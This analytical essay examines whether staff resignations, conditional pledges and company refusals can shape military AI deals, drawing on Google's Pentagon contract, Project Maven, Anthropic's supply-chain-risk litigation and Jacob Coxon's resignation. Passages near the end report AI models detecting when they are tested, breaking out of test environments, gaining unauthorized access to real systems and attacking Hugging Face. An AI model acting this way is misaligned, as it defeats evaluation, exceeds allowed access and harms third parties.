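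When a threat to leave succeeds, nobody leaves, so the number of resignations is a poor measure of employees' influence. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. OpenAI reinstated him, and the mass departure never happened. Investors were also pressing the board, but the employees were in an unusually strong position because Microsoft had offered them jobs and the board could meet their main demand immediately.

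### The campaign inside Google

Alex Turner tried to use this kind of leverage at Google in early 2026. As he recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he first opposed Google's sales of cloud services to US immigration agencies, then turned to military AI when the Pentagon pressed its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" terms. He thought losing ordinary engineers would have little effect on Google, so he looked for one person whose departure would seriously hurt the company. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's 30th employee, who was DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which would make a threat to leave more believable.

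In late February, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Dean, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. They wanted Google to rule out using Gemini for surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. They asked Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop a deal that crossed those lines, according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*. Turner, who organized the petition, says it soon had more than 250 signatures.

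On 9 March Dean was among more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit over the "supply chain risk" label, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. They signed in a personal capacity. Turner says he encouraged Dean to sign and recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind signatories.

The brief seems to have worried the Pentagon. On 18 March the New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. The brief added to their concern that Google might back out again. Turner infers that his campaign contributed to this hesitation, which is plausible given his part in collecting signatures. But the Pentagon's doubts could also have led Google to offer it more generous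 terms to prove that it was reliable.

Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and brought a 25-page proposal for limits on Google's contracts. The proposal would have ruled out AI targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defense. The chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on contracts, with two of its seven seats reserved for Google's cloud division. The body could delay a contract for up to ten days. Management could overrule the body, but would have to disclose doing so in a yearly report to all AI staff.

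Several senior employees had indicated to Turner that they would join Dean if he confronted Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Turner proposed that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not disclosed what else they discussed. On 1 April he sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Their junior colleagues seemed enthusiastic but told Turner that an answer would take months, and the senior staff never answered.

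On 27 April, more than 560 Google employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai an open letter asking him to reject all classified work, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). About two fifths worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud division. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600 signatories, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work went too far.

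News of the signed deal broke almost immediately. Google had not announced it internally, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. The contract gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The government can also request changes to the model's safety settings, The Next Web reported in *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*.

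Google described the agreement as a responsible way to support national security. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms, and that it still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Critics said the contract language behind this commitment is not legally binding, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google did not say in its statements whether the employees' objections had affected the terms.

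In February of that year, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. The petition to Dean dates from the end of that month, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that Turner's campaign achieved anything.

Turner left on 9 June without another job. He thinks he would have stayed only a few more months if Google had not signed, so he personally had little to bargain with, regardless of how easily Google could replace him.

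Dean left in August. Pichai wrote that Dean "wants to try something new" in a memo to staff, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Dean and three other senior Google researchers were founding Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific and engineering experiments. Google would invest in it, supply its cloud computing and collaborate on research. *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup* (Field, 2026) quoted two outside observers who thought the Pentagon deal might have contributed to Dean's decision. No public statement by Dean or Google links his departure to the deal, as Turner acknowledges in a note he added to his essay.

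### Could Dean have stopped the deal?

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner infers that a threat by Dean to leave would probably have won at least some binding limits, and so he guesses that Dean never made one. That guess is weaker than it looks. Turner himself accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his restrictions, so Dean could have threatened to leave and the contract could still have been the same.

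Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Dean made a threat. They think there was a 70 percent chance that Google would sign without binding limits if he did, and a 98 percent chance if he did not. After seeing that the contract has no binding limits, they should lower their estimate only to 0.21/(0.21 + 0.686), or about 23 percent.

Whether Dean could have stopped the deal depends on the relative size of *D* and *K*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 4 percent of its market value, or some $180 billion, on the day Google announced his departure, according to *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google also announced that day that Hassabis was handing over the running of DeepMind, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to Dean. But even 1 percent of it would be $1.8 billion. The classified deal amended a contract worth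 up to $200 million, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. If that contract had been all Google stood to lose, a believable threat from Dean should have been enough to stop the deal.

Google had more than one contract at stake, however, because it also sold to many other agencies and faced antitrust cases. The government had just punished Anthropic for refusing the same terms, and an official acknowledged that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with other companies, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). If Google's executives saw a 5 percent risk that refusing would eventually cost $40 billion, the expected cost was $2 billion, slightly more than the $1.8 billion attributed to Dean's departure. Nobody outside the company knows the real figures, and under plausible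 estimates either cost could be larger.

Dean's leverage also depended on his plans. If Pichai suspected in March that Dean might leave to start a company, rejecting the Pentagon's terms would not necessarily have kept him at Google. The Chinese report says, without giving a source, that Pichai tried several times to persuade Dean to stay. Even so, Google's investment in Discovery Loop and its research partnership with the company probably reduced the harm to Google from losing him.

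### Why group threats unravel

Most engineers have far less leverage than Dean, but they could in principle bargain as a group, because a company that can easily replace any one of them might struggle to replace fifty at once. Turner decided against relying on a large coalition because he expected Pichai to break it up with private offers.

Suppose ten senior researchers agree to resign together over a contract worth $200 million, and the company could cope with losing seven of them but not eight. It has to persuade only three to stay to defeat the threat. Paying each of them a retention bonus of $15 million, the figure Turner imagined, would cost $45 million. The other seven would then achieve nothing by leaving, and may well stay too. A coalition of 20 would be harder to break, since the company would have to keep 13 people at a cost of $195 million. But 20 people are also more likely to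 let the plan leak, and the later recruits are probably less determined.

Doubt can break up a group even if nobody receives an offer. If each of the ten researchers has an independent 90 percent chance of resigning, the chance that at least eight resign is 93 percent. If each has a 70 percent chance, that falls to 38 percent. Anyone who realizes the odds have dropped has less reason to risk their own job, which lowers the odds further.

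The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this kind of dependence in 1978. In his threshold model, each person joins a collective action once a certain number of others have joined. His example was a riot, but it works just as well for resignations:

1. A company has 100 employees with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99.
2. The person with a threshold of 0 resigns regardless of what anyone else does.
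3. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one resignation and follows. The person with a threshold of 2 then sees two, and so on until all 100 have left.
4. Now raise one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person still resigns, but everyone else is waiting for at least two resignations, so the walkout stops at one.

The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. A staff survey would find practically the same opinions in both companies, even though one loses everybody and the other loses a single employee. A manager could unknowingly have the same effect by giving a small raise to the right person.

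The model makes it harder to interpret what happened at Google. The letter to Pichai eventually gathered around 1,000 signatures, but when Turner published his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Some signatories may have been waiting for others to go first. Many others probably never considered leaving, since signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job. About a third of the early signatories were unwilling even to give their names.

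Organizing has also become harder at Google. A former employee who resigned over the 2018 contract told Nolan that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, where employees could have learned how many colleagues shared their views. She also said that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that companies thought AI might replace engineers. Employees who fear a long job search are less likely to carry out a threat to leave, and an employer that expects to automate their work has less to lose if they leave.

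### Conditional pledges

Employees could reduce these doubts by each promising to resign only if enough others do the same. Nobody has to resign first, because the promise isn't binding unless enough people sign. In Granovetter's altered example, the walkout stops after one resignation because two people each have a threshold of 2. If those two agree to leave together once the first person has gone, three people will have resigned. The person with a threshold of 3 then follows, and eventually all 100 leave.

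In a real company, a lawyer or another trusted outsider could collect the pledges confidentially. Each signatory would state how many others must join, and perhaps which kinds of specialist. If enough people signed, the outsider would tell management that the signatories would leave unless it changed a particular policy. A good pledge would also commit them to stay if management agreed, since the threat gives management no reason to change the policy if they intend to leave anyway.

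The pledge is hard to enforce because a court would not force someone to resign. It depends on the signatories' honor unless they also put down a deposit that they lose by staying. People can also disagree about whether a pledge has been broken, as the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons shows. Turner thinks that signatories who stayed after the Pentagon deal broke their word, and that future promises from such people will be less credible. A signatory could answer that supplying a general-purpose model is not the same as supporting autonomous weapons, especially when the supplier says it opposes using such weapons without human oversight.

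Pledges about government contracts therefore need a precise trigger, such as signing any agreement that gives the supplier no right to refuse autonomous targeting. Even then, employees may not know when the trigger has been met. Google's staff learned about the classified deal from the press after the company had signed it. By then, Google would have had to break or renegotiate an agreement with the Pentagon to keep them, which would probably have been harder than declining to sign.

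Confidentiality protects the signatories but weakens their threat. Managers who hear that 50 unnamed people will resign can't tell whether they are about to lose 50 junior engineers or most of the team that trains Gemini. If they learn the names, they can estimate the damage more accurately, but they can also make private offers or move people off important projects. As a compromise, the signatories could reveal only their job titles and seniority, although in a small team that may be enough to identify them.

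Resigning is also much riskier for some employees than for others. A well-known researcher can get several job offers within a week, while a junior colleague on a work visa may have to leave the country. A fund that paid people until they found new jobs would help, and might persuade some people to sign who would otherwise refuse.

A union can solve some of these problems because it already has members, a way to hold votes and often money to support people who stop work. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognize them as representatives of DeepMind's UK staff, which would cover about 1,000 people connected with its London office, according to Fortune (2026). DeepMind replied that the request was at an early stage and that staff had not yet voted to unionize. Union members can also strike, which puts pressure on the company without requiring them to give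 up their jobs. But British law protects strikes over matters such as pay and working conditions, and it might not protect one over the Pentagon's use of Gemini.

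## What happens when a whole company withdraws

A company that refuses a contract withholds the work of all its employees at once, including those who would never have resigned. Losing a supplier could therefore disrupt a national AI program far more than losing an engineer, unless other companies take over the work. Other companies did so, on looser terms, when Google left Project Maven in 2018 and when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026.

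In some ways a supplier is easier to replace than a person. OpenAI can provide a model to the Pentagon without taking it away from any other customer, so the elasticity of supply in the earlier formula is very high, at least until computing power or cleared staff run short. A supplier's model can also keep running on a government network after the supplier withdraws, until somebody removes it, whereas an engineer who quits stops working at once.

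### Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI. Google's part was reportedly worth at least $9 million. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against it and about a dozen resigned. Management resisted at first, but in June it announced it would let the contract lapse in 2019. It also published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

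Project Maven lost little when Google withdrew, because Google gave months of notice and other firms could also build software that recognizes objects in video. Anduril, a defense start-up, joined the project, and Palantir became its main contractor. Maven grew from a tool for drone footage into the command and intelligence system that the military uses today. In 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for it, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's exit didn't stop Maven, though the project might have grown faster with Google's help.

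The new suppliers were also less restrictive. Google had told its staff that its Maven work was for non-offensive purposes, and Palantir made no pledge like the one in Google's principles.

The protest had more effect on Google than on Maven. According to Nolan, it made the company wary of any defense work. It also led Google to make a pledge on weapons and surveillance, but the company dropped it in February 2025, less than seven years later. In its revised principles, Google cited global competition and called on companies and governments to cooperate on AI for national security, EconoTimes reports. A year later, the protest still made some Pentagon officials doubt that Google was dependable.

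### The terms that Anthropic refused

By 2026 Maven's users were analysing intelligence with Anthropic's model, Claude, according to a BBC report republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin describes how the relationship between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations.

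In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

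On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the War Department six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

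Anthropic wanted to keep supplying Claude to the Pentagon, subject to two limits, so it did not exactly withdraw. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it found those limits unacceptable.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have so far reached opposite results.

The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the designation under this law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*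 (2026). But she accepted that the department could choose another vendor.

The second law, from 2018, is broader. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. It concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts, not a supplier's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its own restrictions.

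On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

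### How long replacement took

The Pentagon found another willing supplier within hours. OpenAI announced an agreement on 27 February, the day of the ban, and xAI also accepted "all lawful use" terms. Google followed about two months later, and the list of eight companies came out on 1 May. Smaller firms benefited too. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that defense AI start-ups were getting calls from generals and investors by April.

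Moving the work took much longer. In early March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. In June the department was still testing replacement models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". Michael expected to finish that month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The process took about seven months, at least a week longer than planned.

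It is unclear whether the military lost any capability. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. But he negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo that justified its exclusion, so he is not a neutral judge. The users were probably also comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an older Claude. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But that official mainly blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email, and those limits would apply to any company's model on the platform.

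Even if the new models are equally good, the move took seven months of staff time that the department could have spent on something else. For someone who thinks the work is harmful, that delay is the clearest gain from the refusal under *L*, the work a program loses.

### What the successors agreed to

Anthropic's contract prohibited the two disputed uses outright. OpenAI's appears to be looser but still to set some limits. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that it seemed to guarantee that the military would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He warned that OpenAI had published only part of the contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

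Google's terms appear even looser because, as critics noted, their wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons is not legally binding. Bullock reads the terms as requiring Google to remove any safety feature that prevents the government from doing something lawful. He saw no such obligation in the published part of OpenAI's contract.

These differences may matter more for surveillance than for weapons at present. A Google researcher told Nolan that today's large language models are too slow and too big to run inside a drone, but surveillance is already practical. Legal experts say the government can lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, so a promise to stay within the law does not rule this out.

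Anthropic also could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its stricter terms on government networks, so the bans worked only if officials obeyed them. The real change in conduct, *C*, may therefore be smaller than the change in wording.

The looser terms did not result from Anthropic's refusal. The Pentagon had already rejected the two limits, so Anthropic could stay only by dropping them and letting the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. The worse-successor argument compares a scrupulous supplier with an unscrupulous one, so it does not apply when the customer requires the supplier to give up its scruples to stay. If Anthropic had stayed, it could have kept some informal influence, for example by advising officials on what Claude does badly, but it would have had no contractual right to refuse any lawful use.

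### Why the government refused limits and the companies accepted

The government's first concern was reliability. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connect the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. According to Michael, Anthropic had also suggested that officials could phone for permission if they urgently needed an exception to one of its bans. A commander could reasonably object to waiting for a company to answer.

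Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence that it can. Amodei had also told the department that he did not object to the use the executive had asked about. But the appeals court pointed out that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves through training. The department tests new models before approving them, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

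The other concern was authority. Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A supplier's limits do not override those decisions if the department can buy elsewhere. But they could seriously constrain the department if it depends on one product and an emergency arises that nobody foresaw when signing the contract.

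Both concerns are good reasons to choose another supplier but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a security threat, particularly since Michael emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The companies that accepted had commercial reasons as well as the patriotic ones they gave in public. Besides pointing to its competitors, Google could argue that refusing might carry serious legal and business risks. Anthropic, for example, says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing. Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

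The punishment turned out to be narrower than Hegseth first announced. Government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### Effects on law and later bargaining

Anthropic's refusal has so far had mixed effects on the law. If the appeals court's ruling stands, a supplier that openly insists on limits can receive the same label as a saboteur, which makes the next refusal riskier. Judge Lin's ruling gives suppliers some protection if they publicly criticize the government, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to accept their terms.

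Congress could settle the question by writing limits that apply to every supplier. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress in July. In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, was still urging lawmakers to put safeguards in the defense bill for 2027. Lawmakers were already debating autonomous weapons before the dispute, so Anthropic would deserve only part of the credit for any rules that pass.

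The refusal also gave people a standard for judging other companies. OpenAI had said it supported Anthropic's two limits, and its quick deal led to customer boycotts and the resignation of Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior employee. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. But the pressure faded quickly, and Google's weaker terms attracted less attention two months later.

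Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists more than a dozen briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups including former military secretaries, technology trade associations, civil liberties organizations and Catholic theologians. This support makes the public less likely to see every company that sets limits as disloyal, but it did not lead the Pentagon to restore the contract.

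The most important result for later bargaining may be that the military no longer depends on one model. Michael called that dependence a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". Once staff have adapted their systems to work with several models, removing the next one should take less than seven months. Anthropic's refusal has therefore probably reduced the leverage of any later supplier that refuses.

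### When a supplier is hard to replace

A program can easily replace a supplier when several firms have similar models, because it needs only one of them to agree. Suppose each firm independently has a 20 percent chance of accepting the government's terms. With two firms, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent. With eight, it is 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83 percent. In practice the decisions are not independent, because one acceptance makes it harder for the rest to hold out, and one refusal may encourage others to refuse.

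Replacement is harder when one firm's model is clearly better or when the customer has built it into other systems. Suppose a program gets 100 units of work a month from one model and needs seven months to switch:

- If the old model stays in use during the move, and the move takes up 5 percent of the program's effort, the loss is 7 × 5 = 35 units.
- If the replacement also produces 20 percent less than the old model did, and needs six months after the switch to catch up, the loss is 35 + 6 × 20 = 155 units.
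- If the old model disappears overnight and output recovers steadily from zero over the seven months, the loss is about 350 units.

These numbers are invented, but they show that how a company withdraws can matter more than how good its model is. The Pentagon's phase-out resembled the first case or perhaps the second. Anthropic could not have caused the third alone, because it had no way to shut down the copies of Claude that the military already had. A company that supplies AI over the internet from its own servers could withdraw much more abruptly.

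Even after the official ban, the government evidently still wanted a capability that it could not easily find elsewhere. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it made available for defensive cybersecurity. News reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the War Department, had begun deploying it. White House officials also met Amodei to discuss working together.

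A company that is hard to replace risks being forced to keep supplying the government. The government can't order an engineer to keep working for a private company, but Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic keep supplying Claude without its restrictions. He did not carry out the threat, and other suppliers were available. If Claude had been the only adequate model, Anthropic would have had much more bargaining power, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to compel it.

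## What a public resignation communicates

A resignation can affect a company even if it replaces the engineer the next morning, because colleagues, lawmakers and the public may take the resignation as evidence that the program is more dangerous than they had thought. This effect is part of *S* in the calculation of what leaving achieves. Its size depends on how often people resign from safe programs, and on what the leaver gave up, knew and disclosed.

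### How much to infer from one exit

A costly signal is an act that conveys information because someone who did not mean it would lose too much by doing it. People who give up a large salary to say that a program is unsafe probably believe it, since fewer people will do that than will make the same claim at no loss to themselves.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a program is unsafe. A given insider would resign publicly with a probability of 2 percent if it is unsafe and 0.5 percent if it is safe, perhaps out of a mistaken fear. The insider then resigns:

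1. The chance that the program is unsafe and the insider resigns is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004.
2. The chance that the program is safe and the insider resigns anyway is 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004.
3. The two explanations are equally likely, so the observer should raise the estimate from 20 to 50 percent.

The result depends on the ratio between the two resignation rates, which is 4 here. A high cost usually raises that ratio. If an unworried employee could gain $200,000 worth of fame and job offers from a dramatic exit, losing $50,000 in shares would not deter them, but losing $2 million would. If the higher cost cuts the two rates to 0.4 and 0.02 percent, the ratio rises to 20, and a resignation raises the estimate to 83 percent. But the higher cost keeps most worried people in their jobs, so observers will rarely see the signal.

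The 50 percent figure applies only to an insider the observer had in mind beforehand. Journalists report on whoever leaves, and many people in a large program might leave. Among 1,000 employees who decide independently, the chance of at least one resignation is practically 100 percent if the program is unsafe and 99.3 percent if it is safe. News that some unnamed employee has quit should therefore raise the estimate only from 20 to 20.1 percent.

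The number of leavers is much more informative. The observer should expect about 20 resignations from an unsafe program of this size and five from a safe one:

| Resignations among 1,000 staff | Chance that the program is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 5 | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 12 | 56% |
| 15 | 99% |

Someone who learns that exactly five people have left should become less worried. The estimate rises so steeply after ten departures because the example assumes that the observer knows both rates exactly and that employees decide independently. In practice, colleagues talk, and some wait for others to go first, as in Granovetter's model, so twelve resignations that follow the same conversation may be little more informative than one.

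Outsiders learn more from a public resignation when the person leaving is senior, because few people hold senior posts and they see more of the program. They learn even more when the person gives evidence. If that evidence is a test others can repeat, outsiders don't have to infer anything from the departure itself. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, left the atomic bomb project in 1944 without publicly explaining why, so the public learned nothing from his exit at the time.

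A sacrifice is evidence that the person resigning is sincere, but not that they are right. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert complains that people at the leading companies work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. If he is right, sincere alarm is also common inside safe programs. If the resignation rate for a safe program were 1.5 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the insider's exit would raise the estimate only from 20 to 25 percent.

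### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". As Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

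Most of Coxon's warning was a forecast, which outsiders could not check. He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular misconduct. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also said that models now routinely detect when people are testing them.

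His sacrifice was easier to verify. Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and Coxon left after four, so he forfeited all of his. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He attacked OpenAI even though he still owned shares in it. His resignation is stronger evidence that he was sincere than that Anthropic was careless, because he spent only four months there and worked on making models more capable, not safer.

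By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI had drawn 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, reached about 1 million in February 2026.

Unlike people who had left earlier, Coxon quickly got public support from senior people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that concern about extinction was greatest among the most senior employees. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions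 of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport), the writer Cal Newport, a critic of such predictions, found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

The replies partly solve the problem of the anonymous leaver. Out of thousands of employees, somebody will always quit, but Hubinger is Anthropic's only head of alignment science. He also spoke at an awkward moment, since Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October. But he kept his job, so he gave up less by speaking than Coxon did. Skeptics suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products seem all-powerful, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

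Much of what his colleagues confirmed was already public. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10 percent chance, close to Hubinger's figure, that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly severe. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow AI development. Someone who knew about the survey and the letter had little reason to change their mind in September, but most people who saw Coxon's post probably hadn't heard of either.

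The heads of the companies did not dismiss the warning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution", though he had already signed the July letter. Dario Amodei told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon. In his essay on pacing AI development, published a day earlier, he had expressed the same worry about AI that improves itself. But he and Coxon disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary, whereas Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

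Amodei's agreement with Coxon required no sacrifice from Anthropic, which could carry on building. The blogger paddo concluded that it "cost nothing and changed nothing", but "changed nothing" is too strong. When a chief executive accepts the premise of a warning, opponents of regulation find it harder to dismiss the person who gave it.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's argument was not new, so his argument alone can't explain why his post reached many times more people than Leike's or Sharma's. Several other things had changed:

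- During the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models broke out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In one incident, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI briefed journalists on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and told them it was training a much more powerful one.
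- An interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day.
- That week the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to guarantee the safety of AI "before it is too late".
- Americans had turned against data centers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, dates the shift to February and March, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, polls found that at least 71 percent opposed having one built locally.

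Nobody can separate these influences, because most of them reached the same audience within a few weeks. Sharma's exit is the closest comparison, since he left the same company with a similar warning seven months earlier, but his letter was very different. It described a whole series of interconnected crises and ended with a poem, as PC Gamer noted, while Coxon's first post named two companies and one danger.

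Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg points to research on cascades, in which people adopt a belief because they keep hearing it or because others seem to hold it. A cascade can start when something gets early attention for trivial reasons, and it can spread a false warning as easily as a true one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right. The endorsements are also not fully independent, because each made the next one safer to give.

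Critics alleged that advocacy groups had orchestrated the whole affair. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Paddo answers that arranging coverage in advance is normal for anyone who leaves with a message. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups his plans and asked them to promote the post. He considers this opportunistic but ordinary, and doubts that anyone involved expected the post to spread so far. Some critics also tried to trace the funding of safety fellowships, but paddo found those claims less well supported.

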